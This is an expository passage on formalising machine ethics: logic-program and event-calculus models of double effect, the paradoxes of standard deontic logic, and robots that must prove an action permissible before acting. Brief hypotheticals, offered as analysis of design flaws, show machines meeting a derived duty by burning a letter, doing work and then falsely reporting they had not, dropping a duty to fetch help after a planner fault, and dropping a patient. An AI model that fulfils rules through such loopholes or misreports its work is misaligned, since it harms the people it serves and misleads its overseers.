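Testing whether the good would still have happened without the harm can give the wrong answer when something else would have produced the same good. Pereira and Saptawijaya illustrate the logic with a dry forest that burned after lightning struck it. If a storm is the only explanation, the counterfactual "without the lightning, there would have been no fire" is true. If there was also a barbecue, the counterfactual is false, because the forest would have burned anyway.

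When several explanations fit the facts, the program can evaluate the counterfactual under each of them. It can accept the counterfactual only if it is true under every explanation (a sceptical evaluation) or if it is true under at least one (a credulous evaluation). Here the program judges the action wrong if it accepts the counterfactual, so the credulous evaluation is the more cautious choice.

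In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya give a moral case with this structure. Two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and either country's killings alone are enough to terrorise the enemy. If we remove only one country's killings, the other's still end the war, so each set of killings looks like a side effect.

Pereira and Saptawijaya get the right verdict by treating the bombing as one joint action and removing both sets of killings at once. But someone has to know which harms to remove together. That is easy with two allies and one program, but much harder when many agents contribute to an outcome without a common plan.

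### Judging an uncertain shove

These tests assume that the agent's actions are known. *Moral reasoning under uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Moniz Pereira, 2012) dropped that assumption by combining a system for prospective decisions with P-log, a logic programming language for probabilities. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a version of Footbridge in which a jury must reach a verdict. The man from the bridge is dead and witnesses saw the agent on the bridge, but nobody saw the agent push him.

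The two abducibles are the verdicts, "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" and "not guilty". The program chooses between them based on the probability that the agent shoved the man intentionally, which depends on whether the agent was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. A guilty verdict requires a probability of 0.95. If the jury later learns that the bridge was slippery and the probability drops below 0.95, the program changes its verdict from guilty to not guilty.

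This is a reasonable model of how evidence bears on guilt, but it again takes "intentional" as a basic term, so the program estimates how likely it is that the shove was intentional without saying what would make it so. It also models someone judging an act afterwards. Ian's uncertainty before he acts is different, since he may know what he intends but not whether the man's body will stop the trolley. The jury's threshold doesn't help him decide whether to take that risk.

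### Tracing the causes

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's 2015 program examines what caused the good effect and, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note, deliberately avoids counterfactuals. It combines answer set programming, the branch of logic programming built on stable models, with an event calculus, a set of rules about change over time. In an event calculus, events start and end states of affairs, called fluents. Once started, a fluent continues until an event ends it.

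Such a description lets a program trace the causes of a result. In Footbridge, the shove puts the man on the track, the trolley hits him, and the collision stops the trolley, so the harm lies on the path from the action to the rescue. In Bystander, switching the trolley onto the side track leads to the man's death and, by a separate path, to the safety of the five.

Tracing has an advantage over removal when there is a backup cause. Both allied countries' killings helped to terrorise the enemy, so both are on the path to the end of the war, even though either alone would have been enough.

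This method has trouble with rescues, however, because the good result of a rescue is that something does *not* happen. When Hank throws the switch, he prevents the deaths of the five people on the main track but starts no new state in them. A causal model therefore needs rules for prevention as well as production. Prevention is hard to explain without a counterfactual, such as that the five would otherwise have died.

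A second difficulty is that the actual cause of a rescue may not be the one the agent was relying on. In Man-in-front, Oscar sends the trolley towards a heavy object with a man standing in front of it. Suppose that, unknown to Oscar, the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley by himself, so it never reaches the object. A program that traces the actual causes would classify the man's body as the means of rescue, although Oscar was relying on the object and would have thrown the switch even if the man had not been there.

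In 2017, Berreby and colleagues extended their approach to several ethical theories. Dyoub and colleagues object that the extended framework evaluates an action under one theory at a time and gives no final decision when the theories disagree.

### The Rensselaer conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's approach formalises more of the doctrine than the other two. Their language, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), extends an event calculus with operators for what agents know, believe, desire and intend, and for what they ought to do. For example, **I**(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ should hold. The calculus defines these operators by rules of inference, which specify what one may conclude from them in a proof.

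An action complies with double effect, on their informal version, if it meets these conditions:

- **C1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **C2:** Its net utility is greater than some positive threshold γ.
- **C3a:** The agent intends only the good effects.
- **C3b:** The agent does not intend any of the bad effects.
- **C4:** The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- **C5:** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and the action unnecessary.

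C5 is a condition of regret, which excludes someone who welcomes an emergency as an excuse to do harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that no earlier rigorous treatment discussed it, but they don't formalise it because that would require difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. The formal version therefore has four main conditions, F1 to F4.

F1 as printed has one negation too many. The text says that the action must not be forbidden, so the formula should require that Γ, the agent's background knowledge, does not prove a duty to refrain from it. Instead, the formula requires that Γ does not prove the *absence* of such a duty, which would reject an action that Γ proves to be permissible. Even the corrected formula would accept a forbidden action if the relevant prohibition were missing from Γ.

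F2 adds up utilities from the moment after the action to a time horizon H:

sum over each moment of (utility of the fluents the action starts − utility of the fluents it ends) > γ

When an action ends a bad state, the formula subtracts that state's negative utility, which counts as a gain. It counts a lasting gain again at every moment up to H. A small net benefit can therefore pass a high threshold if H is far enough away or the programmer divides time finely enough.

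F3a differs slightly from its informal counterpart. It requires that the agent intend at least one good effect and that F2 still hold when all the other good effects are left out. F3b requires that Γ not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.

F4 relies on a definition of "means". To check whether one effect is a means to a later one, the program deletes from Γ every formula that mentions a thing involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer happens, the first was a means to it. In practice, the program removes the victim from its description of the world and checks whether the rescue still works.

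The printed definition is wrong here too. The paper defines an operation that keeps only the formulas that don't mention the victim, but then subtracts the result from Γ, which leaves exactly the formulas that mention him. The surrounding text makes clear that the program should reason from the formulas that don't mention him.

### The trolley simulation

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two trolley cases, each with two people on the main track at positions 4 and 5. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 to a second track, where a third person is standing. In the second, the agent can push a third person onto position 3 of the main track, which stops the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. Killing one person to save two gives a net gain of 1 at each moment, so both actions satisfy F2.

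| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
| F1, F3a and F3b | hold | hold |
| F4 | holds (0.49 seconds) | fails (0.055 seconds) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took 0.57 seconds in total. Pushing fails only F4, because without the third person nothing would stop the trolley and the other two would die.

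Pushing passes the intention tests because of how the simulation derives intentions. Γ contains a duty to save both people on the main track. If the agent knows that it is in this situation, believes that it has the duty and does have it, DCEC derives that the agent intends to save them. The simulation never derives an intention to hit the third person, even when the plan depends entirely on hitting him.

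This is a problem for the paper's claim that its version of double effect also covers triple effect through C4. In Loop Track, without the man, the trolley would come round and kill the others, so F4 forbids diverting it, although triple effect allows it. If we drop F4 and rely on intentions alone, diverting the trolley is allowed, but so is pushing someone in front of it, which triple effect forbids. To separate the two cases, DCEC would need a rule that derives an intention to hit the man from Ian's plan but not from Ned's.

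### Harms that share an object with the good

Deleting the victim avoids the problem of closeness. If the harm is the man's death, deleting him removes the collision as well, so a programmer can't excuse the shove by calling the death a further effect of the collision.

But the deletion can remove too much. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give the example of hitting a window with a bat. The definition correctly counts the blow as a means to breaking the window. But it reaches this result by deleting both the bat and the window, and a window that doesn't exist can't break, regardless of what the bat does.

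The result is worse when the shared object is a person. Suppose chemotherapy makes a patient's hair fall out and later cures her cancer. The hair loss is a side effect. But deleting the patient leaves nobody to be cured, so under the definition her hair loss counts as a means to the cure, and F4 would forbid the treatment. Many ordinary medical decisions have this form, because the person harmed is also the person who benefits.

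The table below shows the result of applying each definition to the hard cases. The tracing column assumes a model that follows only the actual causes. This comparison does not appear in any of the papers.

| Case | Double effect | Remove the harm | Trace the causes | Remove the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man on the loop | means | means | means | means |
| Hair loss before a cure | side effect | side effect | side effect | means |
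| Allied bombings, each country tested alone | means | side effect | means | side effect |
| Oscar's man is unexpectedly heavy | side effect | side effect | means | side effect |

Removing the harm and tracing the causes both give the right answer about the shared object, but only tracing gives the right answer about the allied bombings. Tracing gives the wrong answer in Oscar's case, which also has a backup because the heavy object would have stopped the trolley. The two cases differ because the allies meant to use the deaths and Oscar did not. More causal detail about the trolley would not show this, so a program can get both cases right for the right reason only if it represents what the agents believe and intend.

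### Can a logic program represent belief and intention?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that logic programs can't do this safely. Their example concerns knowledge, but the same problem arises for belief and intention. An agent, a, knows that the killer is whoever owns a certain knife. The owner is Moe, but a doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary relation in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, we get this derivation:

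1. **K**(a, Killer(owner(knife))), a premise.
2. not-**K**(a, Killer(Moe)), a premise.
3. Moe = owner(knife), a premise.
4. **K**(a, Killer(Moe)), from lines 1 and 3, by replacing one name for Moe with another.
5. A contradiction, from lines 2 and 4.

All three premises can be true, so the error must be in line 4, which swaps names invalidly, as in the case of Ian's long-lost brother. In a classical system, every statement would then follow.

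ShadowProver, the theorem prover for DCEC, blocks line 4. It alternates between an ordinary first-order prover and separate rules for the special operators. Before it calls the first-order prover, it replaces each statement about knowledge, belief or intention with a single letter. Line 1 becomes, say, p, which doesn't contain "owner(knife)", so the first-order prover has nothing to replace. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, treating the operators as ordinary relations is faster but leads to inconsistency, while encoding all their rules in first-order logic is accurate but can be extremely slow.

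The argument is sound for first-order logic with equality, but it is less clear that it works against the logic programs it was aimed at. Pereira and Saptawijaya interpret their programs so that each name stands only for itself. "Moe" and "owner(knife)" are then different terms, and the program can't swap them unless the programmer adds rules for equality. If the programmer instead writes owns(moe, knife) as an ordinary fact, line 4 doesn't follow.

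Govindarajulu and Bringsjord similarly assume, in their main definition of "means", that everything has at most one name. This assumption rules out line 3, but they also give a more complicated definition without it.

Default negation also changes the argument, because "not knows(a, killer(moe))" is a default in a logic program, not an asserted premise. If a careless rule did produce line 4, line 2 would stop holding. The program would avoid a contradiction but wrongly conclude that the agent knew who the killer was. This may be the more dangerous failure for a system that assigns blame, because nothing signals the error.

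These replies show that a programmer can avoid the contradiction, but not that logic programs represent belief well. If agent a learns that Moe owns the knife, a should conclude that Moe is the killer. DCEC has general rules for reasoning about what agents know and believe, whereas the author of a logic program would need to supply such rules.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs mostly avoid the issue by representing only what the agent believes. For example, the rule "straight_track if foggy" means that fog makes the agent think the track is straight. This works when the agent is judging his own choice. An observer who knows about the loop and wants to judge what the agent did in the fog needs to represent both the real track and the agent's mistaken belief about it.

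DCEC can represent both, as well as Oscar's intention that the heavy object stop the trolley. But its test for "means" never uses that information. F4 gives the right answer about Oscar only because the object would have stopped the trolley without the man. If the object were too light, F4 would count the man's death as a means, even though Oscar's beliefs and intentions were the same.

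## How does deontic logic represent duties, and where does its standard form fail?

Before the Rensselaer calculus can approve an action, a prover must check whether a duty to refrain from it follows from what the agent knows. The answer depends on the rules for inferring one duty from another. If a nurse robot ought to give a patient her tablets and record the dose, it presumably ought to record the dose. It is much less clear what the robot ought to do once it has failed to give her the tablets. Standard deontic logic, the usual benchmark for other systems, works fairly well while everyone fulfils their duties but badly once somebody has broken one.

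### The standard system

The language is propositional logic plus the operator O, which can stand in front of any sentence. As before, P(p) is short for not-O(not-p). The arrow in p → q is the "if ... then" of propositional logic, which is false only when p is true and q is false. So p → q is true whenever p is false, whether or not q is true, and this causes much of the difficulty discussed later.

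On top of ordinary propositional logic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists two axioms and a rule:

- *Distribution*: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p → q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too.
- *Consistency*: O(p) → not-O(not-p). Nobody has both a duty to do p and a duty not to do it. This is von Wright's principle of permission again.
- *Necessitation*: if logic alone proves p, then O(p).

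Necessitation produces some odd duties, such as a duty that the door be either open or not open. McNamara and Prakken point out in *Introduction* that von Wright rejected the rule for this reason. Most later logicians keep it because it makes the mathematics easier. It causes few problems for a machine, since nobody can break a duty of this kind.

O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable from the standpoint of a world w if nobody in it breaks a duty that holds in w. O(p) is true in w if p holds in every acceptable world, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. The semantics also requires at least one acceptable world, which makes the consistency axiom true, because if O(p) and O(not-p) both held, p and not-p would both have to hold in that world. People can break their duties in w, so w need not be acceptable from its own standpoint,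 and O(p) can be true in w even if p is false there.

Standard deontic logic doesn't represent who has a duty. "It ought to be that the patient has her tablets by noon" doesn't settle which of three robots has to bring them. It is also hard to express that a robot must stay out of a decision. Suppose a robot must not bring it about that a patient on another ward goes home, and must not bring it about that she stays. With O as the only operator, the natural attempt is O(not-h) and O(not-not-h), where h means "the patient goes home". The robot will then treat two instructions to stay out of the decision as contradictory orders. Logicians usually deal with this by adding an operator for "this agent brings it about that". The examples below involve one agent at a time, so they don't need it.

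### Two useful results

If p → q is a theorem, then O(p) → O(q) is a theorem too. This is the consequence rule, and its proof is short:

1. p → q is a theorem, by assumption.
2. O(p → q), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. O(p) → O(q), from line 2 by distribution.

The nurse robot has a duty to give the tablets and record the dose. Doing both implies recording the dose, so the robot also has a duty to record it. A separate program that checks only the log can then use this duty without the combined one.

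The combination rule goes from O(p) and O(q) to O(p and q):

1. p → (q → (p and q)) is a theorem of propositional logic.
2. O(p) → O(q → (p and q)), from line 1 by the consequence rule.
3. O(q → (p and q)) → (O(q) → O(p and q)), by distribution.
4. So if O(p) and O(q) both hold, O(p and q) holds.

This rule lets a robot combine its duties into one requirement and look for a single plan that meets all of it. Permissions don't combine this way, as von Wright showed with his example of the promised gift.

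Both rules look like things a designer would insist on, but each of them leads to trouble.

### Burning the letter

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a strange consequence of a duty to mail a letter. "I mail it" implies "I mail it or burn it", so by the consequence rule, O(mail) implies O(mail or burn).

In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. This follows because if I mail the letter in every acceptable world, then in every acceptable world I mail it or burn it. But the derived duty is a terrible instruction, because I can fulfil it by burning the letter. A machine that checks each plan against all its duties will detect that burning the letter breaks the duty to mail it. But if the machine passes only the derived duty to a planner that looks for the cheapest way to fulfil it, the planner will burn the letter if matches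 cost less than stamps. If the post office has closed, burning the letter is the only way left to fulfil the derived duty.

With permissions, the system has the opposite problem and derives too little. If a robot may recharge in the hall or in the kitchen, most people would take this to mean that it may choose either. But P(hall or kitchen) requires only one acceptable world in which the robot recharges in one of the two, so the robot can't infer that it may recharge in the hall.

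Adding the missing principle, that P(p or q) implies both P(p) and P(q), would make every act permitted if any act is. P(hall) already implies P(hall or q) for any q, so the new principle would give P(q). A robot permitted to recharge in the hall would then also be permitted to lock the fire exit.

### One conflict makes everything obligatory

Under the consistency axiom, Ann's conflicting promises about the party, O(p) and O(not-p), imply every sentence by explosion. Dropping the axiom doesn't help much, because the other rules are enough to cause nearly the same damage:

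1. O(p) and O(not-p), Ann's two duties.
2. O(p and not-p), from line 1 by the combination rule.
3. (p and not-p) → q is a theorem, because a contradiction implies everything.
4. O(q), from lines 2 and 3 by the consequence rule.

Since q can be any sentence, it follows that Ann ought to set fire to the house and also that she ought not to. Dropping the axiom allows a situation with no acceptable worlds, and then every sentence trivially holds in all of them.

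Dropping the axiom helps slightly, because the machine no longer proves false things about the weather or the patient's temperature. But after one double booking it still has a duty to perform every action and a duty to avoid every action, so nothing is permitted. If it carries out the duties it can prove, its actions depend on which proof it finds first.

McNamara (2010), in *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations*, traces the problem to an equivalence between having two conflicting duties and having a duty to bring about a contradiction, which holds in any system with distribution and the consequence rule. Yet the two seem quite different, since each of Ann's friends asked for something possible.

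So a logic that tolerates conflicts must also restrict one of the two useful rules. Stopping the machine from combining incompatible duties isn't enough, because it could still derive O(p or q) from O(p), combine this with O(not-p), which is compatible with it, and arrive at O(q) again. Van der Torre and Tan prevent this by splitting the reasoning into two phases. The reasoner may combine duties in the first phase, under a restriction, and weaken them to their consequences only in the second.

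### What Jones ought to do when he stays at home

The next example, which the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, involves no conflicting promises. It did more than any other to push logicians beyond the standard system.

1. Jones has a duty to go and help the people next door.
2. It ought to be that he tells them to expect him if he goes.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them this.
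4. Jones stays at home.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because Jones has broken another one. Machines will often need such duties, because rules about apologising, repairing damage, raising an alarm or handing over to a human describe what to do after something has gone wrong.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the rest. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation gives this:

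1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. not-g → O(not-t)
4. not-g
5. O(g) → O(t), from line 2 by distribution.
6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(not-t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. not-O(not-t), from line 6 by the consistency axiom, which contradicts line 7.

Jones ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, and by explosion he ought to do everything else as well.

In line 2 of the translation, the O covers the whole conditional, while in line 3 it covers only the part after the arrow. English allows either reading for each sentence, so there are four possible translations.

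| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong | Derived duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | not-g → O(not-t) | contradiction | tell, and do not tell |
| O(g → t) | O(not-g → not-t) | 3 follows from 1 | tell |
| g → O(t) | not-g → O(not-t) | 2 follows from 4 | do not tell |
| g → O(t) | O(not-g → not-t) | 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 | none |

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports the same four failures from a course where students test the translations with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs and can search for counterexamples.

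The redundancy has practical effects. In the second row, Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is true in all of them simply because the case never arises. "If he does not go, he *does* tell them" is true in all of them for the same reason. A programmer could therefore reverse or delete sentence 3 without changing any conclusion. The machine in effect has no rule for the case where Jones stays at home, yet it still derives O(t), so it would advise him to ring the neighbours and promise help even though he is not going.

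In the third row, sentence 2 adds nothing, because it follows from the fact that Jones isn't going. That fact makes g → O(t) true, but it also makes g → O(not-t) and "if he goes, he ought to rob them" true. A machine therefore can't rely on any of these to work out what Jones should do if he changes his mind.

The third row at least gives the right result about telling. But the duty to go remains, so by the combination rule Jones ought to go *and* not tell them. That means turning up unannounced, which sentence 2 was meant to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has a clearer example. You promise to help a friend on Friday, and if you break the promise you ought to apologise on Saturday. If you break it, the same translation gives you a duty to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it, so a robot following this duty would do the work and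 then falsely report that it hadn't.

The fourth row yields no duty about telling at all, so the machine gets no guidance on the very question that Chisholm's sentences answer.

### Gentle murder and personal data

James Forrester's 1984 gentle-murder case needs fewer assumptions. Smith ought not to kill his mother. If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. On the most natural reading, the last two sentences imply O(he kills her gently). But killing someone gently implies killing them, so by the consequence rule Smith ought to kill his mother.

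This conclusion contradicts the duty not to kill her, but it would be unacceptable even without the contradiction, and dropping the consistency axiom doesn't block the conclusion. The same problem arises for a care robot that must never restrain patients, but must be gentle if it does restrain one. Once the robot takes hold of a patient's arm, it can derive a duty to restrain her, even though it ought to let go.

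Real regulations have the same structure. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018) describes an example involving the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. Under an agreement with the customer, it must keep the data if it has processed them lawfully. Here, the company has processed some data unlawfully.

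Benzmüller and Parent wrote these statements in standard deontic logic and ran several automated theorem provers on them. The provers derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase them, and that it ought to kill the boss. Benzmüller and Parent had included killing the boss in the vocabulary to make it obvious that the inconsistent statements imply every obligation. A real compliance system would be less likely to contain such a conspicuous example, so an arbitrary duty to transfer a file might go unnoticed.

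### Ranking the worlds

The standard semantics divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once Jones has decided to stay at home, every world still possible is unacceptable, and the semantics cannot rank one above another. The main repair, which Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 and David Lewis developed in 1974, ranks all the worlds from better to worse.

A conditional obligation O(q | p) is then true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty O(q) is the special case in which the condition is a logical truth, so q must hold in all the best worlds overall, which take the place of the acceptable worlds. If worlds keep getting better without end, there may be no best ones. A slightly longer definition covers this case by requiring a world where p and q both hold, such that q also holds in every p-world at least as good as that one.

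Here is a ranking for Jones.

| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | goes and tells them |
| 2 | stays at home and does not tell them |
| 3 | goes without telling them |
| 4 | stays at home but tells them he is coming |

He goes in the best world, so O(g) is true. Of the two worlds where he goes, he tells them in the better one, so O(t | g) is true. Of the two where he stays at home, he keeps quiet in the better one, so O(not-t | not-g) is true. If the actual world is the one ranked second or fourth, he does not go, and all four of Chisholm's sentences are true together.

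None of the four sentences is redundant either. If we swap ranks 1 and 2, Jones no longer has a duty to go, but the two conditional duties remain. Moving rank 3 to the top removes only the duty to tell his neighbors if he goes, and swapping ranks 2 and 4 reverses only the duty to keep quiet if he stays. A programmer who changes the rule for staying at home therefore changes what the machine concludes. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) uses a related idea, a conditional obligation that also rests on preferences, to give a consistent version of the four sentences.

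This approach also handles the gentle murder case. In the best worlds where Smith kills his mother, he kills her gently. The consequence rule now yields only that he kills her in the best worlds where he kills her, which is trivially true and gives him no unconditional duty to kill her.

Ranking worlds also allows for exceptions. If you ask for my salt shaker, I ought to let you use it. It doesn't follow that I ought to let you use it if you ask and I know the salt is poisoned, because the salt isn't poisoned in the best worlds where you ask. A machine can therefore have both a general duty to share the salt and a duty to withhold it when it is poisoned, without writing the exception into the general duty.

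Ross's paradox remains, because any world in which I mail the letter is also a world in which I mail it or burn it. Conflicts of duty are still inconsistent, because p and not-p can't both be true in the best worlds. Someone also has to supply the ranking of worlds, since the logic only determines what follows from it.

### When may a machine act on a conditional duty?

Under the ranking semantics, a machine can't derive O(not-t), the duty to keep quiet, from O(not-t | not-g) and the fact that Jones isn't going. The unconditional duty depends on the best worlds overall, and in those Jones goes and tells the neighbours, so O(t) is still true. If the machine acts on unconditional duties, it makes the same misleading phone call as before.

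Logicians describe this as a problem about detachment, the step from a conditional duty to an unconditional one. There are two ways to take it:

- *Factual detachment*: from p and O(q | p), infer O(q).
- *Deontic detachment*: from O(p) and O(q | p), infer O(q).

The ranking semantics validates deontic detachment but not factual detachment. Validating both would bring back Chisholm's contradiction, because deontic detachment yields "tell" and factual detachment yields "do not tell".

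A machine could skip detachment and look up the best worlds compatible with everything it knows, but it has to know which facts it may take as given. If those facts include its own future conduct, the method can never count that conduct as wrong. For example, given that Smith will kill his mother, he kills her in all the remaining worlds, including the best ones, so the method cannot identify the killing as a breach of duty.

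Some logicians accept factual detachment but reject deontic detachment. They treat a conditional duty as an unconditional duty that follows an "if" stronger than the arrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, they can regard the duty to tell as merely ideal, since it depends on Jones doing what he should. But an agent can then acquire duties by planning to misbehave. If Smith is going to kill his mother tomorrow, he already has a duty today to do it gently, although he could still leave her alone. Likewise, the care robot would have a duty to restrain its patient gently because it was about to restrain her.

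A more cautious rule allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, that is, when nobody can now change it. This works for the promise, because you ought to keep it until Friday is over and, if you haven't, apologise afterwards. McNamara and Prakken observe that the rule doesn't work for Jones, who has to ring before he sets out and could still go while he is on the phone. By the time his absence is settled, advice about whether to ring comes too late to help him.

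Time seems even less relevant in an example Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot gave in 1996. There ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood, and if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be signs, and there are dogs. The owners could remove their dogs at any time, so the dogs' presence is never "settled" in the strict sense, and on that reading nobody would ever have to put up a sign.

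José Carmo and Andrew Jones responded by letting an agent's decisions settle things too. Their system distinguishes what is fixed given what people have decided from what would be fixed whatever they decided. It also has two kinds of unconditional duty, actual and ideal. From O(q | p), a reasoner may derive an actual duty to do q if three things hold:

1. p is fixed, given what people have decided.
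2. q is still possible.
3. not-q is still possible.

Once Jones has decided to stay at home, he has an actual duty not to tell the neighbours. A matching rule, which ignores decisions, gives him an ideal duty to go and tell them. The two duties don't contradict each other because they use different operators. The third condition also keeps Smith from claiming a duty to kill. If the killing is fixed, not killing is no longer possible, so the rule doesn't apply.

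Benzmüller and Parent ran their data-protection example again with Carmo and Jones's logic. The provers derived the duty to erase the data but not the other two, and a program that searches for counterexamples found the statements consistent. This is encouraging, but the test used only unconditional duties, so it did not cover the part of the system that deals with decisions. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020) reports a conflict among the conditions that define the system's semantics, which anyone implementing it would have to resolve.

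*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the paradox in another way, by writing each norm as a constraint that other information can preempt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one treatment that uses defeasible rules of this general kind may confuse a duty that somebody has violated with a duty that something more important has overridden. If Jones stays at home to watch television, he violates his duty to go, but nothing has overridden it. A machine that merely withdraws the duty would find no reason for him to apologise.

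The same encyclopedia contains a more serious objection to Carmo and Jones's system. If actual duties are the ones that guide action, then deciding to break a promise replaces the duty to keep it with a duty to apologise, even while you could still change your mind. This would make it far too easy to escape obligations. The danger is practical for a robot, because the logic takes its planner's decisions as input. If a fault leads the planner to decide against fetching help, the logic removes the duty to fetch help from the list the robot acts on.

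The rule is more plausible when the decision is someone else's. A robot arranging help for the neighbours can reasonably treat Jones's refusal as fixed and send another person. Jones can't reason that way about his own refusal, and the robot shouldn't reason that way about its own choices. To apply this distinction, a designer would have to specify whose decisions count as fixed for whom, but the two operators for what is fixed include no reference to an agent.

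## Can a machine be made to prove that its action is permitted?

Standard deontic logic describes what ought to be the case without specifying who should bring it about. But a robot has to choose what to do, and the people around it will want some assurance before it acts. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform an action only if a prover can show that the action is permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen.

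The people in charge first settle on an ethical code in English. They can choose any code, so a hospital could follow utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and absolute rules about killing. Logicians then translate the code into formulas and add ordinary facts, from general truths about time to the building's floor plan. Before every significant action, the prover must prove from the code and these facts that the action is at least permissible. The robots must also carry out their obligatory actions, except where these tie or conflict.

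The main argument for the proposal is that a proof justifies more trust than testing does. A robot may behave well in a thousand trials and badly in the next, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. But the premises can be wrong. If the record for bed 4 belongs to another patient, the robot can validly prove that it may give a drug and still give the patient the wrong one.

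### What a robot ought to see to

Bringsjord and colleagues turned to the philosopher John Horty's work for a logic that includes agents. Horty (2001) pictures time as a tree that branches towards the future, and each complete path through the tree is a history. A robot can't pick a single history, because other agents and chance also affect what happens, but it can narrow down the histories that remain possible. A choice is therefore a set of histories, and the robot's options at any moment divide the histories still open into sets that don't overlap.

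A robot sees to it that p if p is true in every history in the set it chooses. To define what it *ought* to see to, Horty gives each history a value and compares the choices. One choice dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. If the robot has finitely many choices, it ought to see to p when every undominated choice guarantees p. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, calls this theory dominance act utilitarianism.

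Horty's full definition also covers cases with infinitely many choices. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) gives an example in which an agent can pick any whole number, and the result is worth that number. No choice is best, but the agent ought to pick a number above 2, because 3 is better than any lower number and everything better than 3 is also above 2. The agent has no duty to pick an even number, because every even number is followed by a better odd one.

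Murakami simplifies the tree to a set of possible worlds at one moment and gives axioms for it. Whatever an agent sees to is true, and the rules for duties are much like those of standard deontic logic. An independence axiom ensures that any combination of the agents' choices is possible, so one robot's choice can't remove another's options. She proved that the axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every valid formula, and that a computer can always decide whether a formula is valid. Her proof also shows that every consistent formula has a finite model in which every world has a value of 0 or 1. The same axioms therefore apply whether worlds are ranked on a fine scale or only divided into good and bad.

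Ross's paradox about the letter still arises under the simple definition, because a robot that sees to it that it mails the letter also sees to it that it mails or burns the letter. Some versions of the logic add that an agent sees to p only if p could have been false. This condition blocks the general inference from seeing to p to seeing to p or q, but Murakami notes that the paradox returns if we also assume that agents ought to do only what they can.

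Dominance creates a different problem for robots that work together. Suppose two robots can each lift one side of a patient. It is best if both lift. If neither lifts, no harm is done, but if only one lifts, the patient falls. Lifting is better for each robot if the other lifts and worse if it doesn't, so neither choice dominates and both are permitted. The robots can therefore drop the patient even if each one has proved that its action is permitted. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) replaces dominance with a comparison of expected values, so a robot that assigns a high probability to its partner lifting could have a duty to lift too.

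### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate their method with an example set in a hospital at night. Robot R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition whose severe pain requires an expensive drug. R1 could end its patient's life support to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

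There are four candidate codes. The harsh code J requires R1 to end life support, and J* also requires R2 to delay the drug. The humane code O forbids R2 from delaying the drug, and O* also requires R1 to continue life support. Other formulas grade the four possible outcomes, and the prover checks whether each code implies the best one.

| Code | R1 | R2 | Outcome | Does the code imply the best outcome? |
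|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | ends life support | code is silent | very bad or worst | no |
| O | code is silent | gives the drug | best or very bad | no |
| J* | ends life support | delays the drug | worst | no |
| O* | continues life support | gives the drug | best | yes |

The derivation for O* is short:

1. O* is in force, by assumption.
2. R1 ought to see to it that life support continues, from O*.
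3. R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed, because O* includes O.
4. Both robots do these things, by the assumption that they meet all "stringent" obligations.
5. The best outcome follows, from the formula that grades it.

The proof depends mostly on line 4, which assumes that robots meet their stringent obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot is also obliged to see to it that it has that obligation. In Murakami's simplified worlds a duty holds everywhere or nowhere, so every duty is stringent, and the assumption means that the robots do whatever they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues compare the assumption to a theorem of ordinary modal logic. It can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, because an agent there can always choose badly, so engineers have to make it true by building a controller that obeys the prover.

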